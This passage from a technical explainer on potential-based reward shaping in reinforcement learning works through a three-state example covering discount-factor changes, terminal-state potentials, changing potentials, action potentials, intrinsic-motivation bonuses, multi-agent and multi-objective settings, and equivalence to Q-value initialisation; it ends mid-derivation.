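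One method allows only potential shaping, so the transformed reward stays equivalent to the original in every environment. It represents the potential Φ with a neural network and trains the network by gradient descent to minimise a loss. The loss can be the average absolute reward, which favours rewards that are 0 almost everywhere, or the average change between consecutive rewards, which favours smooth ones.

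The three-state reward shaped with Φ(B) = −10 has values 1, −9, −9, 0 and 12. Minimising the sum of their absolute values gives a reward of −1 when the gamble lands in C, about 0.89 for moving on from B, and 0 elsewhere. The sum falls from 31 to 1.89, compared with 3 for the original reward. The method therefore finds a simple equivalent reward, but not necessarily the one the designer started from.

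Jenner and Gleave added several kinds of shaping, one of them random, to a reward of 1 at a single goal in a 10 × 10 grid. Their method recovered a reward close to the original each time. When they applied it to rewards learned from demonstrations or preferences, the results were still noisy in the grid. In a task where a car has to climb out of a valley, the learned rewards became clearly simpler, though some noise remained. Since shaping could not remove that noise, Jenner and Gleave conclude that it probably reflects real errors in the learned rewards. A larger class of transformations might remove more of it, but the simplified reward might then have different optimal policies from the learned one in some environments.

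## What happens to equivalence when the discount factor changes?

In the three-state example, the direct route is worth 1, the detour 2γ and the gamble γ. The detour therefore beats the direct route only if γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0.4 the detour is worth 0.8, so the agent should go straight to C. Lowering γ below 0.5 thus changes the optimal policy even though the reward function stays the same.

Changing γ can also break the equivalence between two reward functions, since they can have the same optimal policies at one discount factor and different ones at another. Anyone who replaces a reward with an equivalent one has to consider this, even if the original reward would have kept the same optimal policy.

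### One reward at several discount factors

The order of the three actions in the example changes only once, at γ = 0.5, but the ranking of all policies changes whenever γ does. At γ = 0.9, the direct route ties with a policy that takes the detour one time in nine and otherwise gambles. At γ = 0.8, the detour is worth 1.6 and the gamble 0.8, so the mixed policy must take the detour one time in four to tie.

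The optimal policy can also change and then change back as the discount factor γ increases. In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) give an example with one action that gives an immediate reward of 1 and another that gives rewards of 0, then 6, then −8. The second action is worth 6γ − 8γ², which is more than 1 only if γ is between 0.25 and 0.5. Below 0.25 the 6 is discounted too heavily, and above 0.5 the later −8 counts too much. They also prove that for any even number of points between 0 and 1, some decision process with only two policies has an optimal policy that switches at exactly those points.

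### Equivalent at 0.9 but not at 0.8

Suppose a designer shapes the original reward for γ = 0.9 with Φ(B) = −10, as in earlier sections, and an agent then uses the shaped reward with γ = 0.8.

| Action at A | Original, γ = 0.9 | Shaped, γ = 0.9 | Original, γ = 0.8 | Shaped, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| direct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| detour | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| gamble | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

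With a discount factor of 0.8, the 10 that the agent regains on leaving B is worth only 8 when it enters B, so it no longer cancels the 9 lost on entering. The detour therefore loses 1, and the direct route becomes the best action.

The general formula follows from rewriting the added reward. If the designer shapes for γ₁ and the agent uses γ₂, then

γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′).

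The part in brackets is correct shaping for γ₂, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The remainder is an extra reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) for entering s′. In the example, this extra reward is 0.1 × (−10) = −1 for entering B and −0.5 on average for the gamble.

The remainder is the product of the change in γ and the potential, so a smaller change in γ needs a larger potential to have the same effect. Under the shaped reward the detour is worth 2γ₂ + (0.9 − γ₂)Φ(B), and the direct route becomes better once Φ(B) makes the second term negative enough.

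| Discount factor the agent uses | Potentials of B that make the direct route best |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | below −6 |
| 0.85 | below −14 |
| 0.89 | below −78 |
| 0.899 | below −798 |
| 0.91 | above 82 |
| 0.95 | above 18 |

For a given potential, the extra reward differs between states by at most |γ₁ − γ₂| times the gap between the largest and smallest potentials. Over an endless process, it can change the difference in return between two policies by at most that amount divided by 1 − γ₂. If potentials range from −10 to 0 and the discount factor changes from 0.9 to 0.89, the difference in return can change by at most about 0.91. The designer can avoid this error by recomputing γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) whenever γ changes.

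### What remains valid at two discount factors

Suppose one added reward F is potential shaping for both γ₁ and γ₂, possibly with different potentials. Then for all states s and s′,

γ₁Φ₁(s′) − Φ₁(s) = γ₂Φ₂(s′) − Φ₂(s).

Moving the terms in s′ to one side gives

γ₁Φ₁(s′) − γ₂Φ₂(s′) = Φ₁(s) − Φ₂(s).

The left side depends only on s′ and the right side only on s, so both must equal some constant k. Hence Φ₂ = Φ₁ − k in every state. Substituting this into the left side gives (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ₁ = k(1 − γ₂), so Φ₁ is constant and F adds the same number to every reward. Therefore, only a constant shift is valid shaping at two discount factors, and it is valid at every γ below 1 as long as the process never ends.

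This derivation compares every state with every other, including pairs that no action connects. When the environment is known, slightly more transformations can preserve the optimal policies. In the three-state example, a designer can add the same number, of any size, to the reward for every step out of A, because the agent leaves A exactly once, at the start, under every policy. The return of every policy then changes by that number at every γ. A potential at B does not have this effect, because some policies never go there.

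Positive rescaling and redistribution over successor states do not involve γ, so both leave optimal policies unchanged at any discount factor. Changing γ therefore affects different transformations than changing T does.

| Transformation | Still valid if T changes? | Still valid if γ changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Positive rescaling | Yes | Yes |
| Constant shift, in an endless process | Yes | Yes |
| Potential shaping, written on transitions | Yes | Not in general |
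| Redistribution over successor states | Not in general | Yes |
| Optimality-preserving transformation | Not in general | Not in general |

### How far apart equivalent rewards can move

Skalse and Abate prove two theorems about any quantity that potential shaping for γ₁ leaves unchanged, such as the ranking of policies, the set of optimal policies or a Boltzmann-rational agent's behaviour. The first is that for any γ₂ other than γ₁, there are two rewards that give the same quantity at γ₁ but have different optimal policies at γ₂. The second is that among the rewards that give the same quantity as a given reward at γ₁, there are pairs whose STARC distance, computed for γ₂, is the maximum possible or arbitrarily close to it.

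Both theorems require at least one state in which two actions lead to the next states with different probabilities. Without such a state, the agent never has to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, so γ has no influence on which policies are optimal. The extra reward (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) would also have the same average for every action in a state.

The distance can become so great because the potentials can be very large. For example, shaping the original reward for γ = 0.9 with Φ(B) = 1,000 and with Φ(B) = −1,000 produces two rewards that both rank all policies as the original does at 0.9. At 0.8, the first gives an extra 100 for entering B and the second takes 100 away. The detour, the gamble and the direct route are then worth 101.6, 50.8 and 1 under the first reward, and −98.4, −49.2 and 1 under the second, so the two rewards rank them in opposite orders. A smaller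 change in γ only requires larger potentials to produce the same effect, so the theorems hold however close γ₂ is to γ₁.

Restricting rewards to states and actions prevents redistribution but does not help here, because a designer who knows T can still average the potential over the next states. Skalse and Abate mention a narrower class that does avoid the theorems, rewards that are nonzero for only one transition. No two of these rewards differ by potential shaping. This narrower restriction is useful only if the true reward is known to have this form.

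Someone who infers a reward from behaviour runs into the same problem if they are wrong about the demonstrator's discount factor. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator has γ = 0.4 and the original reward, and the observer assumes γ = 0.9. From the demonstrator's choices, the observer infers that the detour is worth 0.8. If they also assume that the step to B gives no reward, they conclude that B gives 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, when it actually gives 2. An agent with γ = 0.9 that learns from the inferred reward takes the direct route, although the detour is optimal under the true reward at that discount factor.

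The inferred reward may be wrong even at the demonstrator's own discount factor. A reward of 1.7 for the step to B and −1 for leaving it also fits at γ = 0.9, since 1.7 − 0.9 = 0.8. But at γ = 0.4 the detour is worth 1.7 − 0.4 = 1.3, which makes it the best action. Skalse and Abate prove that when the inference assumes the wrong discount factor, the inferred reward may have the wrong optimal policies at any discount factor, including the demonstrator's and the assumed one. They also note that people seem to discount hyperbolically, which no single γ describes.

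Observing the same agent at two known discount factors would help distinguish the original reward from the shaped one. Under the original reward, the detour is better than the direct route by 0.8 when γ = 0.9 and by 0.6 when γ = 0.8. The difference of 0.2 equals 0.1 times the reward at B, so that reward must be 2. Under the shaped reward, the gaps would be 0.8 and −0.4, so the reward at B would be 12. In this example, the observer would then know the average reward of every action, up to a constant added to the rewards of all three actions at A.

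### Discounting as a chance of stopping

Discounting by γ gives the same expected return as not discounting when the process has a probability of 1 − γ of ending after each step. In the example, an agent that takes the detour would reach B with probability 0.9 and then collect 2, so the detour is worth 1.8.

Under this reading, changing γ changes the transition probabilities, and shaping fails at 0.8 for the same reason that averaged shaping failed in an earlier section. Without discounting, the added reward would be Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with a potential of 0 after the process ends. An agent that heads for B gets −10 if it arrives and 0 if the process stops on the way. The −9 in the shaped reward is the average of these at a survival probability of 0.9. If a program instead gives −10 only on arrival, the detour is worth 0.8 × (−10 + 12) = 1.6 at a survival probability of 0.8, which is the correct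 value.

### Very patient agents

As γ rises towards 1, the optimal policy eventually stops changing. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every process with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal for all γ close enough to 1. Such a policy is now called Blackwell-optimal.

Grand-Clément and Petrik outline the proof. The Bellman equation for a fixed policy is a system of linear equations in the policy's values. Each value is therefore a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and so is the difference between the values of two policies, which is either 0 everywhere or 0 at only finitely many points. There are finitely many states and deterministic policies, so there is a last point below 1 where the values of two policies cross in any state. Beyond that point, the ranking of the deterministic policies in each state no longer changes, so an optimal policy stays optimal.

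The same argument shows that the range of discount factors splits into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy (reviewed in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, 2026).

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the point above which the optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. In the three-state example it is 0.5. The Blackwell discount factor can be higher than the point from which a particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik show this by adding an action worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ² to the earlier example with payments of 0, 6 and −8. The added action's value peaks at 1 when γ = 0.75, where it ties with the action that pays 1 at once. The action that pays 1 is optimal from 0.5 onwards, but solving the problem at exactly 0.75 could return the added action instead, so the Blackwell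 discount factor is 0.75.

Shaping for a fixed γ moves this threshold and can change the Blackwell-optimal policy. With shaping for γ = 0.9 and Φ(B) = −10, the detour is worth −9 + 12γ and is best only when γ is above about 0.833. With Φ(B) = 20, it is worth 18 − 18γ, which is 1.8 at γ = 0.9 but drops below 1 when γ is above about 0.944, making the direct route best. Two rewards that rank all policies identically at γ = 0.9 can therefore have different optimal policies at every discount factor close enough to 1.

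*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, for a process of limited length, a Blackwell-optimal policy is also optimal without discounting. It also points out that for any finite collection of such processes, one discount factor is close enough to 1 for all of them. However, a policy that is optimal without discounting may not be Blackwell-optimal. If the direct route gave a reward of 2, it would tie with the detour at γ = 1, but it would be better for any γ below 1 because its reward comes sooner.

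How close to 1 is close enough depends on the numbers in the problem. If the direct route pays 1.999, the threshold in the example is 0.9995, so no bound can hold for all rewards. With whole-number rewards between −W and W, n states, and transition probabilities that are all multiples of 1/M, there is one. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, prove that the threshold α satisfies

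(1 − α)/α ≥ 1 / (4 W Mⁿ⁻¹ b),

where b is the largest binomial coefficient of n + 1. They obtain it by comparing only policies that differ in a single state, which leads to polynomials with smaller coefficients than in earlier work.

The three-state example has n = 3, W = 2, M = 2 and b = 6, so the right side is 1/192 and any γ above about 0.995 gives a Blackwell-optimal policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik's 2023 bound requires γ to be within about 4 × 10⁻²⁹ of 1. The true threshold is 0.5, so even the new bound is conservative here.

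In the worst case, however, the threshold can be extremely close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues describe a process in which the agent can stay put for zero reward or take a negative reward to attempt a climb. Each step of the climb succeeds with probability 1/M and otherwise sends the agent back to the start. At the top, the agent receives a reward of 1 per time step forever. With five states, a success probability of 1/10 and a reward of −1 per attempt, the climb is worthwhile only if γ is above roughly 0.9999. Each additional state adds about one more 9 to this threshold. The paper's upper and lower bounds match in the factor Mⁿ⁻¹ but not in the binomial coefficient, and the gap between the bounds is wider for deterministic processes.

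### Offsetting a lower discount factor with a value estimate

Learning algorithms usually need less data and computation at a lower γ, but the lower γ may change the optimal policy. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, compensate by changing the reward too. Let h be an estimate of V⋆ at the true discount factor γ₁. An agent that uses a lower γ₂ receives the reward

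R(s, a, s′) + (γ₁ − γ₂)h(s′).

The bonus replaces the part of the next state's value that the lower discount factor removes. If h equals V⋆, nothing is lost, because

E[R + (γ₁ − γ₂)V⋆(s′) + γ₂V⋆(s′)] = E[R + γ₁V⋆(s′)] = Q⋆(s, a).

V⋆ therefore also solves the Bellman optimality equation of the new problem, and the optimal actions and their values are unchanged.

In the three-state example V⋆(B) is 2 and V⋆(C) is 0 at γ₁ = 0.9. With γ₂ = 0.5 and no bonus, the detour and the direct route would tie at 1. The bonus for entering B is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, which gives:

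- direct: 1
- detour: 0.8 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.8
- gamble: 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9

These are the original values at 0.9. With γ₂ = 0 the bonus is 1.8 and the agent needs no planning at all.

The method preserves the optimal policies but can change how the other policies rank. Suppose B had a second move to C that gave no reward. A policy that takes the detour and then this move earns 0 under the original reward, less than the direct route. With γ₂ = 0.3, the bonus for entering B is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the same policy earns 1.2 and beats the direct route. This happens because the bonus is based on the best possible future from B, and the agent receives it even if it then makes a mistake there.

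The bonus is the remainder from the shaping formula, with h as the potential. Cheng and colleagues note that applying ordinary shaping with h for γ₁ and then using γ₂ differs from their method only by potential shaping that is valid at γ₂. A potential equal to V⋆ would therefore have been safe at 0.8, but Φ(B) = −10 was not, because it is a very poor estimate of V⋆(B) = 2. Cheng and colleagues prefer the bonus form because it keeps values on the original scale.

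An estimate does not have to be exact. At γ₂ = 0.5, any positive h(B), with h(C) = 0, keeps the detour ahead of the direct route. In general, if h is within ε of V⋆ in every state, perhaps after adding a constant, Cheng and colleagues prove that the policy that is optimal in the new problem loses at most

ε(1 − γ₂)²/(1 − γ₁)²

in the original one. For γ₁ = 0.9 and γ₂ = 0.5 that is 25ε. Bounding the two sources of error in their proof separately gives a tighter limit of 2ε(γ₁ − γ₂)/(1 − γ₁), or 8ε, which also shrinks to 0 as γ₂ approaches γ₁.

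The shape of the estimate h can matter more than the quality of the policy it comes from. Cheng and colleagues tested the method on a row of ten cells, where the best policy at γ₁ = 0.9 always goes right. With γ₂ = 0.45 and h = 0, the agent followed a short-sighted policy. Using that policy's value function as h did not correct this, but using the value function of a policy that moved at random did. The random policy earned even less from the starting cell, but its values followed the same trend along the row as V⋆.

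## Does the guarantee hold with finite episodes, changing potentials or several agents?

The guarantee for potential shaping relies on the discounted potential of the last state shrinking to 0, as it does in an endless process with a bounded potential. But most training uses episodes that end when the agent reaches a terminal state or runs out of time, and the potential of the last state can then change which policy is best.

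### The potential of the last state

Suppose a designer gives the terminal state C of the three-state example a potential of 10 and leaves A and B at 0. Each step into C then adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward. The direct route has a return of 1 + 9 = 10 and the detour 0.9 × (2 + 9) = 9.9, so the direct route becomes optimal. The agent receives the extra 9 on both routes, but one step sooner on the direct one. Any potential above about 8.9 at C has this effect.

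The guarantee holds if C keeps leading back to itself, as in earlier sections. Each step in C then adds a shaping reward of 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and these penalties have a discounted total of −10, which cancels the bonus. If the program ends the episode at C, the agent avoids these penalties and keeps the bonus.

| Action at A | Original | Φ(C) = 10, process continues in C | Φ(C) = 10, episode stops at C | Cost of 1 per step, episode stops at C |
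|---|---|---|---|---|
| direct | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| detour | 1.8 | 1.8 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| gamble | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9.45 | −0.55 |

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. The reward is 0 for entering the first and 100 for entering the second, but their potentials are 1,000 and 10. With shaping, the rewards become 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent wrongly prefers the first state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

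The remedy is to set the potential to 0 in the state where an episode ends. The shaping reward on the last step then cancels whatever the agent gained or lost from changes in potential along the way. Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the shaping reward on the final step, but the 2017 paper explains that this only moves the problem one step earlier. With Φ(B) = −10, for example, the agent would lose 9 on entering B and never get the 10 back on leaving, so the detour would be worth −7.2.

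Without discounting, terminal states can have any potential as long as they all share the same one, because every episode that ends collects it exactly once. With discounting, the amount collected also depends on when the episode ends, so the guarantee fails in the example above even though it has only one terminal state.

A time limit has the same effect as a terminal state. Suppose the episode stops after one step and Φ(B) = 10. The direct route gives a reward of 1 and the detour gives nothing, but shaping adds 9 for entering B, so the detour looks better. Grześ's rule therefore applies to the state the agent is in when time runs out. That state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

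The rule of setting the last state's potential to 0 assumes that the learner also gives that state a value of 0. Some programs cut an episode short only for convenience and add an estimate of the rewards that would have followed. If that estimate is the shaped value V(s) − Φ(s), it already subtracts the potential, so setting the potential to 0 would introduce an error.

Long episodes reduce the problem but may not remove it. A potential of 10 after 100 steps adds about 0.0003 to the return with a discount factor of 0.9, but about 3.7 with a discount factor of 0.99.

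### A cost for every step

Adding a constant to every reward is equivalent to giving every state the same potential. Subtracting 1 at each step with γ = 0.9 therefore gives every state a potential of 10, including C, which breaks the zero-potential rule. In the last column of the table, the direct route is worth 1 − 1 = 0 and the detour is worth −1 + 0.9 × (2 − 1) = −0.1. Each value is the one in the previous column minus the potential of 10 at A.

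The step penalty changes the optimal policy because it stops when the agent reaches C, so a shorter route incurs less of it. A designer who wants a constant shift without this side effect can add the penalty for the missing steps when the agent enters C. An endless penalty of 1 per step from C onwards is worth −10 at C, or −9 when discounted to the step that enters C. With this addition, the direct route is worth −9, the detour −8.2 and the gamble −9.1, which restores the original gaps. A designer may, however, add a step penalty to make the agent hurry, in which case the penalty is part of the task.

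A bonus at every step can keep the agent from finishing. Suppose B also has the "wait" action, which keeps the agent in B and gives a reward of 0, and the designer adds 0.25 to every reward before the episode ends. Leaving B is worth 2.25, but waiting forever is worth 0.25/0.1 = 2.5. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) have language models write reward code, and they warn that repeated bonuses like this can favour longer episodes or delay their end. They add that a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate this way but can still change which trajectories the agent prefers.

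### Potentials that change during training

Designers often want to improve the potential while the agent learns, for instance by setting it to the agent's latest value estimates. The 1999 theorem covers only fixed potentials, and some researchers had argued that an agent cannot settle on a policy until its rewards have settled. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved otherwise for shaping rewards of the form

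F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrives in s′. The potential the agent gains on entering a state is then the same number that it loses on leaving, even if the designer has revised the potential in the meantime. The sum telescopes as before, and only the potential of the starting state at the starting time remains. The authors also report that the guarantee held in experiments with random potentials that never settled.

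If the potential changes over time, the guarantee depends on subtracting the potential a state had when the agent entered it. Suppose Φ(B) is −10 when the agent enters B, and the designer changes it to 5 before the agent leaves. Entering gives a reward of −9. If the program uses the old potential when the agent leaves, leaving gives 2 + 10 = 12 and the detour is worth 1.8 as usual. If it uses the new one, leaving gives 2 − 5 = −3 and the detour is worth −11.7.

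Programs that store past transitions and learn from them again can make a similar mistake. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways to update the stored rewards. If the program recomputes only the potential of the state the agent enters and keeps the recorded potential of the state it left, the reward for entering B is 4.5 and the reward for leaving it is still 12, so the detour seems to be worth 15.3. If it recomputes both potentials, the reward for entering is 4.5, the reward for leaving is −3, and the detour is worth 1.8 again. The second way amounts to ordinary shaping with the newest potential. Each update then gives the program a new shaped problem with the same optimal policies, but the theorem doesn't establish how well the program learns as the problem changes.

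*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) takes the second way. A vision language model compares pairs of images of the environment and chooses the one it judges closer to the goal. The system learns a potential from these choices, updates it throughout training, and recomputes the stored rewards after each update. It also sets the potential to 0 in terminal states, since a learned potential would not otherwise be 0 there. Mistaken choices by the model make the potential less helpful but do not change the optimal policies.

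Bahrpeyma is more cautious than Devlin and Kudenko about what a changing potential may depend on. If it depends only on time, we can add time to the state and apply the theorem for fixed potentials. The same works for a summary of past experience that follows its own Markov process, such as a belief about where a hidden object is. But if the potential depends on the learner's value estimates, stored data or current policy, the theorem holds only for a much larger process whose states include all of these. Bahrpeyma warns that this does not imply that the optimal policies stay the same in the original environment.

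The potential of the starting state is fixed before the agent acts in an episode, but part of the difficulty is that the agent's actions may change that potential for the next episode. If the potential of A fell by 1 each time the agent took the direct route, each direct trip would lower the starting potential of every later episode and so raise its return by 1. An agent would take this into account if it maximised its return over its whole lifetime, but not if it maximised each episode separately.

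### Potentials on actions

Advice often concerns actions ("take the detour") and not states. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended potentials to state-action pairs in 2003. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, restate their rule as

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. The sum telescopes again, but what remains is −Φ(s₀, a₀), and the agent chooses a₀. The shaped values are

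Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a),

so the shift now differs between the actions of a state, and the action with the highest Q′ may not be the best one. The agent has to add the potential back and choose the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

Suppose a designer wants to encourage the detour and gives it a potential of 1, with 0 for everything else. Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that this lowers the reward for the detour instead. The agent loses 1 for taking it and gets nothing back in B.

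| Action at A | Q′ | Φ | Q′ + Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| detour | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| gamble | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

An agent that takes the action with the highest Q′ goes direct. Potentials on actions are therefore not a safe change of reward in the sense of the earlier sections, because they also require a different rule for choosing actions.

### An attempt to turn any bonus into a potential

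Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to let a designer write down any bonus R†(s, a) and have the program find a potential for it. Their program learns Φ as a value function for the negative of the bonus, alongside the main task. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′, a′)].

Rearranging gives γE[Φ(s′, a′)] − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a), so the average shaping reward equals the bonus the designer asked for. Because Φ changes while it is being learned, they combined potentials that depend on actions with the changing potentials of Devlin and Kudenko. The telescoping sum then leaves −Φ₀(s, a), where Φ₀ is the potential before learning began. They concluded that if every potential starts at 0, this term disappears and the agent can choose actions in the usual way.

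In their test, an agent had to cross a 20 × 20 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, with a bonus for every move right or down. When they added the bonus directly, the agent did worse and worse over 100 episodes, because it found a loop that let it collect the bonus repeatedly. With their method, it learned faster than an agent without any bonus.

But the conclusion conflicts with the converse theorem of 1999. If the average shaping reward equals R†, the agent is maximising R + R†, and R† can be any bonus. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the argument fails because the term −Φ₀(s, a) is correct only for a choice the agent makes at the start. At a later time t, the agent's shaped values differ from the original ones by the current potential Φₜ(s, a), which is no longer 0.

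In the three-state example with a bonus of 1 for taking the direct route, the program learns a potential of −1 for that action and 0 for the rest. The shaping reward for the direct route is therefore 0 − (−1) = 1, which makes the direct route worth 2 and the detour 1.8. An agent that relies on the starting potentials of 0 wrongly takes the direct route.

Adding the current potential of −1 brings the direct route back to 1 and restores the right choice. But it also removes the bonus from the comparison, so the advice no longer affects what the agent does once the values have settled. Bahrpeyma lists later work by Behboudian and colleagues among the methods that allow a temporary distortion, since the agent reaches the unshaped problem's policy only in the limit.

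### Bonuses that the agent pays back

Many agents receive intrinsic motivation bonuses for visiting new states or being surprised. These bonuses depend on what the agent has done before, so no fixed potential of the state can produce them. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to convert them into potential form. The agent receives each bonus as usual, then loses the total at the last step of the episode.

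Suppose the agent gets a bonus of 1 for entering B and, one step later, a penalty of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, for entering C. The penalty is larger because a reward one step later counts for 0.9 as much. The discounted bonuses and penalties in every episode then sum to 0, whatever the agent does. The potential of the last state is not 0, but the potential of the first state contains the same sum and cancels it. So the zero-potential rule is sufficient but not necessary. The guarantee also assumes that no bonus depends on actions the agent takes later.

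Forbes and colleagues tested the method in two small grid environments. They report that it kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and could speed up training.

A long episode with one large deduction at the end may be hard to learn from. Bahrpeyma describes a generalisation from the same group that can deduct each bonus in parts. Half might be deducted after one step and half after three, with each part enlarged to make up for the discounting. The optimal policies stay the same if the deductions cancel every bonus in full by the end of the episode and no bonus is deducted before the agent receives it.

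In 2025 the group dropped the requirement that the bonuses cancel. Their newer method, which Bahrpeyma also reviews, estimates the values of the task and of the bonuses separately. At each step it corrects the bonus just enough to keep the originally optimal actions equally good and better than all others. This resembles the transformations that preserve optimal policies in a single known environment, except that the learner estimates the values itself.

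The proof assumes that training ends in a stable policy. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game that requires long exploration, the method kept the benefit of the novelty bonuses, while agents trained with the earlier corrections did no better than an agent without bonuses.

Lidayan and colleagues (2025) allow the potential to depend on everything the agent has experienced so far. The shaping reward is

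γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁),

where hₜ is the agent's history up to step t. Their main result concerns learning algorithms instead of policies. A designer may want the algorithm that learns best on average over many possible environments, and the best algorithm stays the best if the added reward is such a potential difference. As with the 1999 theorem, there is a converse, so the form is necessary as well as sufficient.

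In ordinary reinforcement learning their guarantee is weaker. If φ is bounded and never falls during training, the agent's policy eventually comes within any chosen distance of the optimum. This is because φ must eventually almost stop rising, and from then on the agent has almost nothing to gain by pursuing the bonus.

### Several agents

When several agents learn in the same environment, the best policy for one depends on what the others do. The usual solution concept is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) extended the guarantee to this setting. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* that potential shaping preserves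 the set of Nash equilibria and that no other added reward does so in every game.

With several agents, the proof that potential-based shaping is sufficient hardly changes. Shaping lowers an agent's return from state s by Φ(s), whatever policies the agents follow. An agent's gain from switching policies therefore stays the same, so a set of policies is an equilibrium after shaping exactly when it was one before. Each agent can have its own potential, as long as they are all 0 in terminal states. For the converse, Lu and colleagues build a game in which only one agent's actions matter. That agent chooses between a direct route and a route through a middle state, much as in the single-agent proof.

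Grześ uses a small game to show why terminal potentials also matter with several agents. Two agents receive the same rewards. The first agent's opening move leads either to a safe state, where both then receive 9, or to a risky one, where both choose between two actions and receive 10 if their choices match and −10 if they don't. The equilibria lead to the outcomes with rewards of 10 and 9. Suppose the game ends after these two steps, γ is 0.9, and a designer gives the outcome with a reward of −10 a potential of 30. The shaped reward for reaching that outcome is −10 + 0.9 × 30 = 17, so choosing different actions becomes a new equilibrium. Setting the potential to 0 at the end of the game removes this equilibrium.

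Even correct shaping can change which equilibrium the agents reach. Agents that choose at random in the risky state receive 0 on average, so early in training the safe state looks better, and they may choose it and receive 9. A potential that draws them to the risky state could give them time to learn to coordinate, and then they would receive 10. The guarantee covers only the set of equilibria, which can have different returns, so shaping can raise or lower the agents' final returns. This doesn't happen with a single agent that learns an optimal policy, because all optimal policies are worth the same.

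Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 proof for changing potentials also applies to several agents, with the same limit on what it guarantees.

### Several objectives

Some problems have several rewards, such as speed and safety, and no agreed way to weigh them. The usual solution is the Pareto front, the set of policies for which no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues prove in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that potential shaping leaves the true Pareto front unchanged, with one agent or several. Shaping each objective subtracts the same number from that objective's return under every policy, so it doesn't change how policies compare.

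Suppose the three-state example also has a safety reward, worth 3 on the direct route, 0 on the detour and 1 for the gamble. The returns are then (1, 3), (1.8, 0) and (0.9, 1). The direct route beats the gamble on both objectives, so the Pareto front consists of the direct route and the detour, both before and after any shaping.

Someone still has to pick a policy from the front, and shaping can affect that choice. Shaping doesn't change which policy has the highest weighted sum of the objectives, because every policy's sum falls by the same amount. But it can change the choice if the rule is to maximise the worse of the two returns. Before shaping, the direct route is better under this rule, since its worse return is 1 and the detour's is 0. If shaping subtracts 5 from the first objective, the returns become (−4, 3) for the direct route and (−3.2, 0) for the detour, so the detour is better.

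## If the optimal policy stays the same, does learning stay the same?

Two rewards can have the same optimal policies even if an agent quickly finds one under the first reward and never finds one under the second. The theorems compare finished policies, not how an agent learns them. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, call their version of the shaping theorem "a fixed-point statement, not a convergence-rate statement". It describes where learning ends if it succeeds, but not how long it takes.

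### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table with an estimate of Q for every state and action. After each step, the agent updates the estimate for the action it took:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, the maximum is over the actions a′ in the next state, and the learning rate α is between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the error in the old estimate.

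Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners. One receives potential shaping, while the other receives only the original reward but starts with estimates that are higher by Φ(s) for each state s. Wiewiora proved that the same experiences change both tables by the same amounts.

The three-state example shows this when Φ(B) = −10, the other potentials are 0, and α = 0.5. Both learners take the detour and then move to C.

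| | Learner with shaping | Learner with changed starting values |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate, detour | 0 | 0 |
| Starting estimate, move on | 0 | −10 |
| Reward for the detour | −9 | 0 |
| Error | −9 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = −9 | 0 + 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −9 |
| New estimate, detour | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| Reward for moving on | 12 | 2 |
| Error | 12 − 0 = 12 | 2 − (−10) = 12 |
| New estimate, move on | 6 | −4 |

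To see why this always happens, suppose the unshaped learner's estimates are exactly Φ(s) above the shaped learner's in every state. Its error is then

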